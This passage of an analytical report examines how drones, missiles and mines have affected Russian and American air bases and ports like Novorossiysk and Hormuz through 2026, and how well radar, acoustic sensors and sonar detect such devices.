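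The share of the fleet knocked out is also in dispute. Ukraine's president said the operation had knocked out over 30% of Russia's bombers. The Insider estimates that 12 to 14 bombers were out of service at least temporarily, or up to 15% of the whole fleet and about 20% of the aircraft fit for combat. *Russian military planes hit by Ukraine drone strikes* (Burke, 2025) reported that on the first day Russia said only that "several aircraft" had caught fire. If 12 aircraft were destroyed, Ukraine used about ten drones for each one, and each drone cost less than a used car.

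Russia's bombers were firing cruise missiles at Ukraine again within a week. CSIS had expected attacks on air bases to limit Russia's ability to strike Ukrainian cities and possibly help slow its summer offensive. The Insider found that Russian air raids grew heavier instead, from an average of about 90 drones and missiles a day in January to 140 a day in August. Drones made up 95% to 97% of these weapons, and few of them depend on bombers, so losing a dozen bombers could not have reduced the total much. But the remaining bombers also flew more missions.

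### What the bombers lost by moving

To prevent another such raid, Russia moved most of its Tu-95MS and Tu-160 bombers to the Far East, mainly to Ukrainka. The Insider puts the base about 8,000 kilometres from the war zone, but other estimates give 6,000, which fits better with The Insider's own figure of just over 12,000 kilometres for a round trip. The bombers still fire from the same areas over southern Russia and the Caspian Sea, and still stop for fuel and weapons at Engels, on the Volga, or Olenya, in the Arctic.

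A typical Tu-95MS mission used to take four or five hours of flying and now takes about 23. The engines are reportedly limited to 200 flying hours a year for each aircraft, which was once enough for 40 to 50 missions but now covers only eight or nine. Using an hourly rate from the late 2000s, The Insider also estimates that a Tu-160 mission now costs nearly $500,000, up from $80,000–100,000.

The move therefore cut the number of missions each bomber could fly within the limit by about 80%, while the drones destroyed a far smaller share of the bombers. Missions still became more frequent, which suggests that Russia was using up the engines' remaining life faster or ignoring the limit. Both bombers are hard to replace, because Russia stopped making the Tu-95 in the early 1990s and builds only a few new Tu-160s, using parts left over from Soviet times.

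Accounts of what happened next differ somewhat. UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian state outlet, described a later shift from bombers to ground-launched Iskander missiles. The Insider's figures run only to the summer of 2025, so both could be right about different months. In December 2026, *More Russian Tu-95s sit idle than Ukraine destroyed* (Zoria, 2026) reported that open-source analysts had counted 55 Tu-95s. Only 24 were active, and 22 of those were about 6,000 kilometres from Ukraine. Of the rest, more were sitting idle, some without propellers, than Ukraine had destroyed.

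The idle aircraft are consistent with long flights wearing out the fleet, but age and a shortage of spare parts could have the same effect, and some may have been grounded before Spider Web. The counts show a connection in time but don't establish the cause.

One morning's raid thus led to months of extra wear, without Ukraine having to attack again, because Russia chose to keep its bombers far away. *Moving All 10 Tu-160s, 37 Tu-95MS Bombers to russia's Ukrainka Air Base*, from the Ukrainian defence news site Defense Express, argued in November 2026 that moving the bombers had proved easier than building shelters for them at Engels. The move did not make them completely safe. Later in 2026, long-range drones flew about 800 kilometres to Engels and destroyed a Tu-95MS, according to the Security Service of Ukraine's *Tankers, strategic bomber, oil depots and military facilities* (2026).

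### Ukraine's campaign in 2026

Nobody has repeated Spider Web on the same scale. A year later, CEPA judged that the operation would be hard to copy but that smaller attacks were easy to multiply. Ukraine has increasingly relied on long-range drones and missiles launched from its own territory.

Drone attacks on airfields were already frequent in 2025. The SBU, Ukraine's security service, claimed that its drones had struck at least 15 aircraft on airfields that year (Newdick, 2026, *Ukrainian Drone Strikes On Parked Russian Aircraft Seen In “Greatest Hits” Video*). That figure presumably excludes Operation Spider Web, since the agency claimed 41 aircraft for that operation alone. By spring 2026, Ukraine's general staff was reporting strikes on aircraft up to 1,676 kilometres from the border (Institute for the Study of War, 2026, *ISW Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, May 1, 2026*).

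Repeated drone attacks have led Russia to stop keeping combat aircraft permanently at Yeysk, a base on the Sea of Azov about 180 kilometres from the front, though it may fly some in shortly before a mission. On May 15 Ukrainian drones destroyed a Be-200 amphibious aircraft there and damaged a helicopter. They attacked again on August 30. Militarnyi's *Drones Attack Yeysk Airbase, Fire Breaks Out* (2026) describes a fire that satellites detected spreading from the aircraft parking area towards the runway, followed by what looked like exploding ammunition.

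The runway at Yeysk is apparently still usable, so its availability in the strict sense may be close to normal. But aircraft that only pass through need fuel, weapons and crews ready at the right moment, and mechanics cannot do long repairs on them there. Alerts also take time. Militarnyi reports a drone alert over the region that lasted from 02:58 to 05:33. If an alert that long stopped flying every night, the base would lose about a tenth of each day even if no drone hit it.

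Strikes on airfields also target equipment and ammunition. The Institute for the Study of War (2026) reported in August that Ukraine was intensifying its strikes on airfields and drone launch sites in southern Russia. Ukrainian officials said they had also hit an air defence system, a radar and an ammunition depot at Yeysk on the night of the fire there. At Millerovo, a base about 170 kilometres from the front, they reported hits on a drone launch site, ammunition depots and two radars, one of them an RSP-27, which guides aircraft in to land. Satellites detected heat at both airfields, which confirms fires but not what burned.

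An airfield that has lost its landing radar can still be used on a clear day but is harder to use at night or in fog. An ammunition fire can stop bombing missions without damaging any aircraft. Radars and depots are also much easier to damage than a runway, which small charges can hardly break.

Militarnyi's *Biggest Losses Since Operation Spiderweb* (2026) used satellite images, and photographs and videos taken at air bases, to count at least 11 aircraft and two helicopters that Russia lost in October 2026, its worst month since June 2025. Seven of the aircraft were Su-34s, which drop most of the glide bombs Russia uses near the front. A missile strike destroyed two of the Su-34s at the Marinovka airfield, so the monthly total overstates what drones did.

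Ukraine's military intelligence estimated the Su-34 fleet at about 140 aircraft in October, so the seven lost that month were 5% of it. The same agency says Russia received 22 new ones in the preceding 12 months, while RUSI expected 11 for 2025 and the Polish site Defence24 estimated 14. At those rates Russia can replace one or two a month. A campaign that destroyed fewer than that would not shrink the fleet, but one that destroyed seven every month would cut it by nearly half in a year. One month of losses is not enough to show which is closer to the usual rate.

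In November Ukraine's general staff said it had hit five more aircraft, three MiG-31s and two Su-34s, at Savasleyka, about 420 miles inside Russia. Ukraine had already struck the base in August (Cole, 2026, *Map Shows Long Range Ukraine Strike That Damaged Five Jets*). The general staff did not name the weapon in its statement, and Russian bloggers guessed it was Neptune missiles or jet drones. They also mocked the base's defences, which included tyres on the real aircraft and pictures of aircraft painted on the tarmac.

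Russia continued to fly in large numbers during the campaign. Ukraine's president said it dropped over 1,600 aerial bombs on Ukraine in the week before the Yeysk fire. That is a better measure of what the airfields could still do than any list of wrecks, and it suggests that by late August the strikes had not come close to stopping the bombing.

Drones have changed where Russia keeps its aircraft. Militarnyi's *Ukrainian Strikes Force Russia to Relocate Transport Aviation Deeper Into the Country* cites a comparison of satellite images showing that the large Il-76 transports had almost disappeared from Pskov, near the Estonian border. RFE/RL's *The Coverup* describes how Russia has rebuilt air bases across the country and in Crimea to protect the aircraft that remain. Moving transports farther away wears their engines and also reduces the cargo they deliver, because an Il-76 that first has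 to fly west from a distant base can make fewer deliveries in a week.

The strikes of 2026 look much more like attrition than Spider Web did. They hit the same bases repeatedly, damage many kinds of equipment and add to Russia's costs between attacks. Russia has been able to absorb those costs partly because it has so much territory to retreat into, an option that a small country with every airfield within range would not have.

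### The war with Iran

When the war began on February 28, 2026, Iran had far more weapons than the militants in Syria. In an article republished by Asia Times, Horowitz and Kahn report that Iran's one-way attack drones killed American service members, hit buildings in Bahrain, Kuwait and the Emirates, and destroyed important American radars. CEPA reports that the United States also lost tankers and airborne early warning aircraft that were parked in the open, like the Russian bombers. It does not separate the aircraft destroyed by drones from those destroyed by missiles.

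Destroying a tanker or early warning aircraft also weakens the forces that depend on it. A fighter based 1,500 kilometres from its target may need a tanker to get there and back, so one wrecked tanker can ground several undamaged fighters. The US Air Force has fewer than 20 of its main early warning aircraft, and each covers an area that would otherwise need many ground radars.

Some attacks were launched from much closer. In March an Iran-backed militia flew FPV drones into a parked Black Hawk medical helicopter and an air defence radar at a base complex near Baghdad. The attack resembled those Vick studied, in which a small group fired from outside the perimeter at targets in plain view, but this group could steer each shot and film the result. It released the footage as propaganda, with the helicopter's red crosses blurred out.

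A single Shahed drone, probably launched from Lebanon by Iran's allies, hit Britain's Akrotiri base in Cyprus and left a large hole in the hangar that houses American U-2 spy planes. The military damage was limited to that building, but CEPA adds that Cypriot hotels and airlines then reported mass cancellations.

Neither account gives how long any base stopped flying, so it is hard to judge how close Iran came to closing one. An attack in June 2025, before the war, offers a rough guide for civil airports. Iran fired 14 ballistic missiles at the American base at Al Udeid, and one got through. Qatar closed its airspace shortly before the attack and reopened it a few hours later, soon after midnight. The civil airport was undamaged, but airliners had to divert or turn back, and the delays lasted well into the next day.

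The war lasted less than six weeks before it paused on April 7. According to Horowitz and Kahn, air defences in several countries were nearing exhaustion by then. If the defenders had run out of interceptors, Iran might have turned its raids into real attrition, but its own stocks of drones and launchers were also under attack. The war paused before either side's limits became clear.

### Airports closed by sightings

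Drones can close a civil airport for hours without attacking it. A drone that hit an airliner's engine or windscreen on approach could cause a crash, so controllers stop flights after a credible report until they are satisfied that the sky is clear. Drones closed large European airports several times in 2025, and CEPA names Copenhagen and Munich among them.

Copenhagen Airport closed for almost four hours on the night of September 22, 2025, after witnesses reported two or three large drones nearby. Airlines cancelled around 100 flights, and the closure affected about 20,000 passengers. The police decided not to shoot at the drones because debris could have fallen on passengers, parked aircraft or fuel. The drones left before anybody could trace them, and the airport reopened with no damage.

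One such night barely affects the airport's availability. A four-hour closure once a week would leave an airport open about 98% of the time, and one every day would leave it open about 83% of the time. Travellers' delays last longer than the closure because aircraft and crews end up in the wrong cities. The disruption costs the attacker almost nothing, and a mistaken report can close the runway without any drone being flown.

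Reports of drones closed the runway at London's Gatwick Airport for about 33 hours in December 2018, as new sightings kept arriving before controllers felt able to reopen it. The disruption affected about 140,000 passengers. The police later accepted that some of the sightings might have been of police drones, and nobody was convicted over the incident.

An air force at war would usually accept more risk than that, and most military pilots would still take off after an unconfirmed sighting. But American planners also count on airliners from private carriers, many of which use civil airports and fly with civilian crews. In a crisis, those carriers' rules and insurance could matter as much as the condition of the runway.

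Attacks on the services around an airport can have a similar effect. The Conflict Intelligence Team (2026) noted in September that Sochi Airport in southern Russia had restricted refuelling "for technical reasons", possibly because of a Ukrainian strike on fuel supplies. According to Ukraine's president, Russian strikes on Kyiv's two airports in the same week prevented an aircraft carrying American negotiators from landing there. The negotiators flew to Rzeszów in Poland and took a train to Kyiv.

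## What have mines and sea drones done to ports?

A false report of a naval mine can close a harbour for weeks, while a false drone sighting can close an airport for a few hours, because searching the seabed takes much longer than searching the sky. Navies have mined the waters around ports for more than a century. In 1904, Russian and Japanese mines sank three battleships off Port Arthur, a Russian naval base in China. The record of mining ports is a useful test of the forecasts about slow, hidden weapons.

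### Four mining campaigns

In March 1945 American B-29 bombers began dropping mines by parachute into Japan's harbours and straits, in a campaign called Operation Starvation. By Japan's surrender in August they had flown 1,529 sorties and laid 12,135 mines, which sank or damaged 670 ships, or about one for every 18 mines. Cargo through the port of Kobe fell from 320,000 tons in March to 44,000 tons in July, and Japan abandoned 35 of its 47 main convoy routes. The Americans lost 15 bombers.

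Mines caused only part of this. Submarines and aircraft had already sunk much of Japan's merchant fleet, and fire raids burned large parts of Kobe in the same months. But no other mining campaign comes as close to the attrition of ports. The bombers returned to the same waters for months. Some mines let several ships pass before exploding, so one ship's safe passage was weak evidence that the water was clear. Japan assigned about 350 vessels and 20,000 men to clearance and still fell behind, like the single repair crew that faces four hits a day. However, the attacker was the stronger side and controlled the air, and its mines weighed up to about a ton each.

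In Korea in 1950, mines helped the weaker side delay an American landing. North Korea, with Soviet help, had laid about 3,000 mines off the port of Wonsan, many from small local boats. American commanders planned to land a Marine division there on October 20. Mines sank two American minesweepers on October 12, and a fleet of about 250 ships steamed up and down the coast until crews had cleared a channel. The Marines landed on October 26, six days late. The delay did little harm to the campaign because South Korean troops had already taken the city by land. It could have done far more if the Marines had been needed to rescue a force ashore.

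The best-known figures on the cost of mine damage come from a ship at sea, the frigate USS Samuel B. Roberts, which struck an Iranian mine in the Persian Gulf on April 14, 1988. The explosion tore a hole about five metres wide in the hull, broke the keel and injured ten sailors, but the crew kept the ship afloat. The mine, a 1908 design, cost about $1,500. The repair cost about $90 million, or 60,000 times as much, and the ship was out of service for more than a year. That ratio leaves out the mines that hit nothing and the American retaliation four days later, in which Iran lost several vessels and two oil platforms.

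The clearest example of mines closing a port is Haiphong, North Vietnam's main port, in 1972. In May, American aircraft dropped 36 mines in its approach after announcing that the mines would become active three days later. A few foreign ships left in time and more than 20 stayed. No large ship entered or left for about 300 days, although the mines there sank none. The US Navy swept the waters for about six months in 1973 and set off only one mine, because most had already destroyed or disabled themselves as designed.

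### Why suspicion is enough

A search that finds nothing makes mines less likely but does not rule them out. Suppose a harbour master thinks there is a 50% chance that the channel is mined, and a search would find the mines 90% of the time if they were there. After one search finds nothing, the chance that the channel is mined is 0.05/0.55, or about 9%. After a second search also finds nothing, it is about 1%, if the second search does not miss mines for the same reasons as the first.

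A shipowner can compare that risk with the cost of waiting. If a ship has a one-in-ten chance of striking a mine in a mined channel, its risk after the first search is about 0.9%. If a strike would cost $50 million, the expected loss is about $450,000, or nine days of waiting for a ship that costs $50,000 a day to keep idle. The second search cuts the expected loss to about a tenth of that, or about one day of waiting. The owner would therefore save money by waiting up to about eight days for the second search, even without counting the danger to the crew.

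False mine warnings become less believable each time a search finds nothing. An attacker with real mines can lay more after each search, and needs only a few to make later false warnings believable.

### Ukraine's sea drones

Ukraine had almost no navy when Russia invaded in February 2022. It had lost most of its fleet when Russia seized Crimea in 2014, and its sailors sank their one large warship to keep the Russians from capturing it. So Ukraine built sea drones, uncrewed boats packed with explosives. The best-known type is about five and a half metres long, sits low in the water and can travel hundreds of kilometres. A pilot steers it by satellite link, so it has less autonomy than a mine.

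In October 2022 Ukraine attacked the harbour of Sevastopol in Crimea, the main base of Russia's Black Sea Fleet, with sea and aerial drones, but did little damage. In August 2023 a sea drone badly damaged a landing ship near Novorossiysk, a Russian port nearly 600 kilometres from Odesa. In early 2024 sea drones sank a missile boat, a landing ship and a patrol ship within about five weeks. By then Russia had moved most of its larger surface warships from Sevastopol to Novorossiysk.

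For a while, Russian helicopters were effective against Ukraine's drone boats. Ukraine then fitted some boats with heat-seeking missiles and, by its own account, shot down two helicopters and damaged a third. In early 2025, other boats carried small flying drones close enough to reach Russian air defences on land. The boats became more capable over these years but did not get smaller.

### What drove the fleet out of Sevastopol?

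An Asia Times article from early 2025 attributes the fleet's retreat mainly to sea drones and credits them with preventing a Russian blockade of Ukraine's ports. Its author openly sympathises with Ukraine and delivers donated weapons to Ukrainian units, but the retreat is not in dispute.

Wills (2025), in *Drone Revolution, or Prudent Military Action?*, published by the Center for Maritime Strategy, an American think tank, doubts that the Black Sea Fleet's withdrawal from Sevastopol shows a drone revolution. Russian fleets have often withdrawn when threatened, and this one moved from Sevastopol to Novorossiysk in both world wars. By 2025 its surface ships had no offensive mission, since Russia had no apparent plan for a landing, and Russia had few ships that could fire cruise missiles at land targets. Keeping the surface fleet within range of attack would have gained Russia little. Wills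 also notes that Russian submarines went on using Sevastopol.

Missiles were probably a more immediate cause of the Russian fleet's large move to Novorossiysk than sea drones were. Ukrainian anti-ship missiles sank the fleet's flagship, the Moskva, in April 2022. In September 2023 cruise missiles wrecked a landing ship and badly damaged a submarine in dry dock at Sevastopol, then struck the fleet's headquarters. Reports of the move followed within weeks of these strikes, which hit a dry dock and a headquarters building that sea drones cannot reach.

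The most likely explanation for Russia's withdrawal is that missiles made the harbour too dangerous for surface ships, and sea drones made the open water around Crimea dangerous too. Missiles explain less of the ships' caution at sea after they left, because sea drones carried out the sinkings of early 2024. Russia's habit of withdrawing under threat then led it to give up most of its use of a major naval base whose quays were largely intact.

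Ukraine's ports closed when Russia invaded, and Ukraine mined the approaches to Odesa against a landing. Grain ships sailed again from August 2022 under an agreement with Russia brokered by the United Nations and Turkey. Pilots led the ships through a safe channel, so nobody had to clear the other mines. When Russia left the agreement in July 2023, Ukraine opened its own route along the coast. Few shipowners used it at first. A government-backed insurance scheme followed in November, and by early 2024 grain exports by sea were close to their pre-war rate. Russian drones and missiles have since hit silos, quays and ships around Odesa many times, but the ports have kept exporting.

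### Attacks on Novorossiysk

Novorossiysk is both a naval base and one of Russia's largest commercial ports. An attack there in August 2023 stopped civilian ship movements for a few hours. In November 2025 a combined drone and missile attack stopped oil loading for about two days.

An attack two weeks later had a longer effect because it damaged equipment that ships needed. On November 29 sea drones badly damaged one of three offshore moorings near the port, where tankers load crude that arrives by pipeline from Kazakhstan. A second mooring was already out of use for maintenance, so the terminal lacked its usual spare and relied mainly on the third into January 2026. Exports fell. The moorings are floating buoys connected to pipelines. They are far easier to damage than a concrete quay and slow to replace.

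On December 15 the SBU announced that an underwater drone had struck a submarine at its pier in Novorossiysk. *Lessons from the Drone Wars* (Laird, 2026) describes the submarine as "neutralized" and adds that Ukraine had first destroyed the only Russian patrol aircraft in the Black Sea region that might have detected the drone. Russia's fleet denied that the attack had damaged any vessel. Satellite images showed a broken section of pier close to the submarine's stern, which confirms an explosion there but not whether it damaged the hull.

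Laird was introducing his own book on drone warfare, and he readily accepts Ukrainian claims. In the same article he repeats the SBU's disputed count for Operation Spider Web. It is safer to conclude that an underwater drone entered a defended harbour and exploded within metres of a valuable target than that it put the submarine out of action for good.

### The Strait of Hormuz

The war with Iran put many more ships at risk. The Strait of Hormuz is the only sea route to the ports of Kuwait, Qatar, Bahrain and Iraq, and to most of those in the Emirates. Iran closed the strait after the war began on February 28. Iran threatened and struck merchant ships, seized some and laid mines. Fighting paused in early April, an interim deal followed on June 17, and the ceasefire collapsed on July 8.

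The 2025 average was about 138 ships a day, according to JMIC (2026), the Joint Maritime Information Center, which sends naval warnings to merchant ships. UKMTO's *Voluntary Reporting Area Overview* (2026), from the British office that collects reports of attacks on shipping, gives running totals from which the traffic in each phase can be worked out:

| Period in 2026 | Ships a day, both directions | Share of the 2025 average |
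|---|---|---|
| February 28 to June 7 | 6 | 4% |
| June 8 to July 7, around the interim deal | 21 | 15% |
| July 8 to August 6, after the ceasefire ended | 7 | 5% |

These totals understate the true traffic because they include only ships that broadcast their position, and many captains switched off their transmitters to avoid attack. JMIC (2026) reported that in late September independent trackers saw fewer than ten ships a day, while American figures showed about 30. In mid-November UKMTO added the American figures to its own and reached 308 passages in a week, or 44 a day, about 65% below the pre-war level. It warned that it could not verify the American numbers, which appear in *Gulf Oil Exports Recover as Hormuz Shipping Struggles* (Schuler, 2026).

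Oil recovered much faster than shipping. Gulf exports in October were at 74% of their pre-war level. Crude was back to about 82%, while refined fuel and liquefied gas were still at about half. A few supertankers can carry a great deal of crude, and some of it goes by pipeline to ports outside the strait. An army would probably be able to get its most urgent cargo through on a few large ships but would struggle to move everything else.

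Shipping through the Strait of Hormuz is still disrupted. In early December, EconoTimes' *Hormuz Transponder-Visible Crossings Fall to 6% of Prewar Baseline* (2026) reported that traffic by ships broadcasting their position was about the same as in the war's first months.

### Eighty mines and an empty channel

Ships normally pass through Hormuz in two marked lanes in the middle of the strait. In June the UN's International Maritime Organization estimated that these lanes held about 80 mines, according to gCaptain's *IMO Estimates There Are 80 Mines in Hormuz’s Shipping Lanes* (2026). Ships instead kept close to Iran's coast, on a route Iran controlled, or close to Oman's, where the United States guided them. In the first week of August UKMTO recorded no ships in the middle lanes.

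American forces announced in late August that they had cleared the lanes, about ten weeks after the interim deal and four months after the first preparations, but traffic did not return to normal. INTERTANKO, the main association of tanker owners, called the clearance necessary but "not sufficient on its own". Iran still insisted on its own route, and JMIC warned of drifting or uncharted mines. Schuler (2026), in *INTERTANKO*, also reports that Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed a supertanker had struck two mines, and that the American command replied that no ship had struck a mine in the strait.

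If the American statement was right, mines had emptied the main lanes for six months without hitting a ship. That would repeat the pattern at Haiphong, except that shipowners at Hormuz also had missiles and drones to fear. Both sides have an interest in the answer, since Iran gains if captains believe that every route it has not approved is mined, and the United States gains if they believe the lanes are safe.

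The dispute continued into December. The Guards said that five tankers had struck mines on December 1 alone (gCaptain, *Iran Says Tanker Catches Fire After Hitting Sea Mine*, 2026). Maritime security agencies usually attribute such incidents to unknown projectiles and count fewer of them, but UKMTO itself believes that most attacks on ships go unreported (Schuler, *Fog of War Deepens in Hormuz*, 2026).

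### The fire at Fujairah

Fujairah, on the Emirates' east coast, lies outside the strait and receives crude by pipeline from Abu Dhabi, so the port was an obvious way to export oil during the closure. On March 3 a fire broke out in its oil zone. According to a photograph caption published with Horowitz and Kahn's article, debris from a drone that air defences had shot down started the fire. That drone would count as a success in an interception rate, but a drone shot down near fuel tanks can still start a fire, so the rate overstates how well such a port is protected.

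A news photographer found a tanker at the port on May 6, so the fire had not closed it for good. Congestion lasted longer, with about 165 ships waiting off Fujairah and the neighbouring port of Khor Fakkan in mid-November. JMIC blamed the congestion across the region mainly on restricted passage through the strait and less on port capacity.

### Berths, ships, insurers or crews?

Damage to berths rarely limited trade. The clearest exception is the mooring near Novorossiysk, where damage limited exports for about two months. Kobe lost ships and safe channels as well as buildings, and at Wonsan the only obstacle was the mines in the water outside the port. Ports in the Gulf could have handled far more ships than came.

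Ships were not scarce either, at least in 2026. Large tankers can survive a good deal of damage. In 1987 the supertanker Bridgeton hit an Iranian mine on the first American-escorted convoy of the Tanker War and kept sailing. Its escorting warships, which had thinner hulls, then followed behind it for safety. In the eight incidents that UKMTO recorded in one week of November 2026, three ships continued their voyages, three needed help and none was reported sunk. The ageing American reserve fleet would have fewer ships to spare.

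Insurers raised their prices, which slowed trade without stopping it. Before the war, cover for one passage cost about 0.125% of a ship's value. Rates rose several times over in the first ten days of the war, and in mid-June Hilotin described them in *Hormuz passage* as still high. If the rate reached 1%, cover for a $100 million tanker would cost $1 million a voyage, or 50 cents a barrel on a cargo of two million barrels. With crude above $100 a barrel at times, many owners could pay that. Owners of small ships with cheap cargoes could less easily afford it, which may be another reason crude shipments recovered first.

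Owners' and crews' decisions mattered most, and all three routes open to them were unattractive. The middle route was suspected of being mined. Iran demanded payment for passage on its side, and the US Treasury warned companies against dealing with the bodies that collected it. Most reported projectile strikes after July 6 happened on the route off Oman. By December, attacks in the region had killed at least 24 seafarers. INTERTANKO's members said they would decide on each voyage themselves and put crew safety first.

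A single incident could change those decisions. A few days after the June deal, traffic reached its highest level of the war, according to Stephen's *Hormuz traffic hits post-war high, uncertainty persists*. Then, on June 25, something struck a container ship off Oman. Other ships turned back, and the International Maritime Organization cancelled its plan to bring out freighters stuck in the Gulf for months.

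Trade returned within hours or days when an attack was brief and left the equipment intact, as at Novorossiysk in 2023. Odesa's grain exports took about half a year to recover after Ukraine opened its own route. Shipping through Hormuz was still far from normal after nine months, as the editor of the shipping publication Lloyd's List had predicted in June in The Jerusalem Post's *Shipping may only resume after strait cleared of mines*. Recovery time depended mostly on whether shipowners expected another attack. Armies can order their own ships to sail, but they also rely on private ships, whose owners and crews would weigh the same risk.

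### What underwater drones can and cannot do

Navies and survey companies use unarmed underwater drones to map the seabed, and American forces used them in the strait to find more than 100 suspected mines. Armed underwater drones are much less proven. The best-documented case of one reaching a target in a defended harbour is the attack at Novorossiysk, where the target was tied to a pier.

Water hides a submerged drone but also makes it hard to control. Radio and satellite navigation signals reach only a very short way below the surface, so the drone has to estimate its position from its own movement, and the error grows with distance. Sound travels further but carries little information, and cameras work over only a few metres in a murky harbour. A pilot can steer a surface drone all the way to a moving ship, but can do little to guide a submerged one without a cable. An uncabled drone therefore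 has to act on its own for most of the journey, and its software has to recognise the target from poor sensor data.

Faster drones have shorter range because drag rises with the square of speed. A drone that travels twice as fast uses about four times the energy per kilometre, so it covers a quarter of the distance on the same battery. Heavy torpedoes are fast but run out of energy after some tens of kilometres. A glider moves at about one kilometre an hour and would need about 42 days to travel 1,000 kilometres. At the 2% daily loss rate used earlier, 43% of gliders would arrive, a far higher share than for a crawling machine that takes three months.

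Water transmits an explosion more strongly than air does, so a charge beside a hull does far more damage underwater than above the surface. Even so, an underwater drone that could threaten a warship would weigh hundreds of kilograms or more.

Since the 1980s the US Navy has had a mine that a submarine launches like a torpedo. It travels to its position, settles on the bottom and waits for a ship. Newer drones could do this from further away and without a submarine nearby. Nobody has yet used drones this way in a campaign against a port, so there is no record of how many would arrive, how many would still work after months in salt water, or what they would cost in large numbers.

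## Can the devices be found and stopped?

Water hides underwater drones, and aerial drones are partly hidden because they are small and fly low. To keep a site open, defenders have to detect the device, identify it, stop it, and then confirm that nothing dangerous remains. By December 2026 Ukraine was stopping about nine in ten of the ordinary propeller-driven drones that Russia sent, but confirming that a road or seabed held no weapons was still slow.

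### Radar, microphones, cameras and sonar

Radar sends out radio pulses and measures the echoes. It works at night and over long distances, but the pulses travel in nearly straight lines, so a low-flying drone stays below the horizon until it is close. A radar on a 10-metre mast can detect a drone flying 50 metres up when it is at most about 42 kilometres away, and hills and buildings shorten that distance. A Shahed-type drone covers 42 kilometres in about 14 minutes, and a jet-powered one in about eight.

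A drone's small size further shortens the range at which radar can detect it. *Low-Altitude Wireless Networks* (2026), a technical survey, cites tests by the UK's Civil Aviation Authority in which a standard airport radar could not reliably track small quadcopters beyond 500 metres. Radars designed to find drones do better. Radar echoes weaken with the fourth power of distance, because the pulse spreads out on the way to the drone and the echo spreads out again on the way back. A drone that reflects a sixteenth as much is therefore detectable at half the distance, so an attacker has to shrink a drone a great deal to reduce the detection range modestly.

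Drones can be hard to detect by radar because they fly slowly, not only because they are small. Radar separates moving objects from the ground by the Doppler effect, the change in frequency that motion causes in an echo. *Clutter-Resilient ISAC for Low-Altitude Wireless Networks* (2026) explains that the echoes of slow, weakly reflecting drones are often lost among those from the ground, which leads to both missed detections and false alarms. Small drones also reflect about as much as birds do. *Multi-Target Micro-Motion Parameter Estimation using MIMO-FMCW Radar with Limited Measurements* (2026) reports that their spinning propellers add a pattern to the echo that helps to distinguish them from birds. A drone that has landed to wait produces neither this pattern nor a Doppler shift.

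Ukraine uses microphones to detect drones that fly too low for its radars. *A closer look at Lithuania's Sky Fortress acoustic drone detector system* (Kaszeta, 2026) describes the network, called Sky Fortress, whose microphones sit in small dishes on radio towers and telephone poles. Software recognises the sound of an engine and uses the microphones to locate it. Lithuania announced in October 2026 that it was fielding the same system.

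The microphones are cheap. NSATU's *Acoustic Sensor Systems for Artillery and Drone Threat Detection in Ukraine* (2026), from the NATO command that coordinates aid to Ukraine, counts about 14,000 sensors at $400 to $1,000 each. It puts the cost of a network of 9,500 at under $5 million, roughly the price of one Patriot interceptor. A NATO official quoted in Euromaidan Press' *“It’s crazy!” NATO marvels at Ukraine’s cheap acoustic sensor system* put the cost of covering the whole country up to a height of 1,000 metres at under €50 million. This higher figure may include installation and communications.

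Ukraine controls roughly 485,000 square kilometres, so each of 14,000 sensors would have to cover about 35 square kilometres and detect a drone from about 3.3 kilometres away. That is plausible for a Shahed, which has a loud petrol engine. Sound takes about ten seconds to travel that far, and a jet-powered drone moves nearly 900 metres in that time, so the software has to allow for the delay.

In 2024 the American general James Hecker said that a person with six hours' training could shoot drones down with a gun, using a tablet that showed flight paths from the network (reported by ITC.ua). NSATU cites one raid in which Ukraine stopped 80 of 84 drones. That was a single good result, and the paper, which was drafted with the help of AI tools, relies on press reports. Its figures also seem to come from different dates, because it counts 14,000 sensors but gives 12,500 as the number needed for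 full coverage.

Small electric drones are much quieter. *Improving acoustic drone detection generalization through pretraining and data augmentation* (Reuter, Ohlenbusch and Rollwage, 2026) reports tests of detection software on recordings of quadcopters and similar craft in northern Germany. With the threshold set so that 1% of drone-free seconds triggered an alarm, the software recognised about 99% of one-second clips when the drone was within 50 metres, about 80% at 50 to 100 metres, just over half at 100 to 150 metres and about 3% at 150 to 200 metres. A microphone with a range of 150 metres covers about 0.07 square kilometres, so a port of four square kilometres would need nearly 60. The port could afford that many, but a drone flying at 25 metres per second crosses the last 150 metres in six seconds.

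Front-line noise makes the task harder still. In *Acoustic UAV Detection in Battlefield Scenarios*, Vilhurin, Sydorskyi and Shevtsov (2026) used recordings from Zvook, a Ukrainian developer of acoustic sensors, and tested their software in a season and places that were new to it. They raised its F1 score, which combines the share of drones detected with the share of alarms that are real, from 55.4% to 78.6%. If both shares were 78.6%, the software would miss more than one drone in five, and more than one alarm in five would be false.

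Cameras are better for identifying a drone than for finding it. A camera with a 60-degree field of view and an image 4,000 pixels wide would show a 30-centimetre drone one kilometre away as about one pixel. A zoom lens shows the drone clearly but covers only a small part of the sky, so another sensor has to point the camera first. Darkness, fog and trees can also hide a drone from a camera.

Radio receivers can pick up the link between a drone and its pilot, sometimes before the drone takes off. But *EchoHawk* (2026), a study of acoustic detection, notes that this method fails against autonomous drones that transmit little. It also fails against drones that a pilot steers through an optical fibre.

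Underwater, defenders rely mainly on sonar, which detects objects by sound. Sonar is difficult to use in harbours because ships' engines are noisy, sound bounces off quays and the bottom, and layers of warm or fresh water bend the sound's path. Sonars that guard harbours against divers typically have a range of several hundred metres. The US Navy still trains dolphins and sea lions to find mines and swimmers, and in 2022 satellite images showed that Russia had placed dolphin pens at the entrance to Sevastopol harbour.

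### Many harmless objects, few weapons

A sensor that is right most of the time can still produce mostly false alarms if weapons are rare. Suppose a harbour floor holds five mines and 1,000 harmless objects of similar size, such as rocks, anchors and oil drums. If the sensor flags 90% of the mines and 5% of the harmless objects, it flags four or five mines and 50 harmless objects, so about 8% of the alarms are real.

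Smaller mines would make this worse because a harbour floor holds more small objects than large ones. A fast drone at night has far fewer lookalikes. The table applies the same detection rates to all three cases:

| What the defender is searching for | Weapons | Harmless lookalikes | Alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast drones in a night raid | 50 | 20 | 46 | 98% |
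| Mines on a harbour floor | 5 | 1,000 | about 55 | 8% |
| Much smaller mines on the same floor | 5 | 4,000 | about 205 | 2% |

The numbers are only illustrations, but they show why slow and motionless devices are harder to deal with than fast ones, even with equally good sensors. The defender can raise the alarm threshold to reduce false alarms, but will then miss more weapons.

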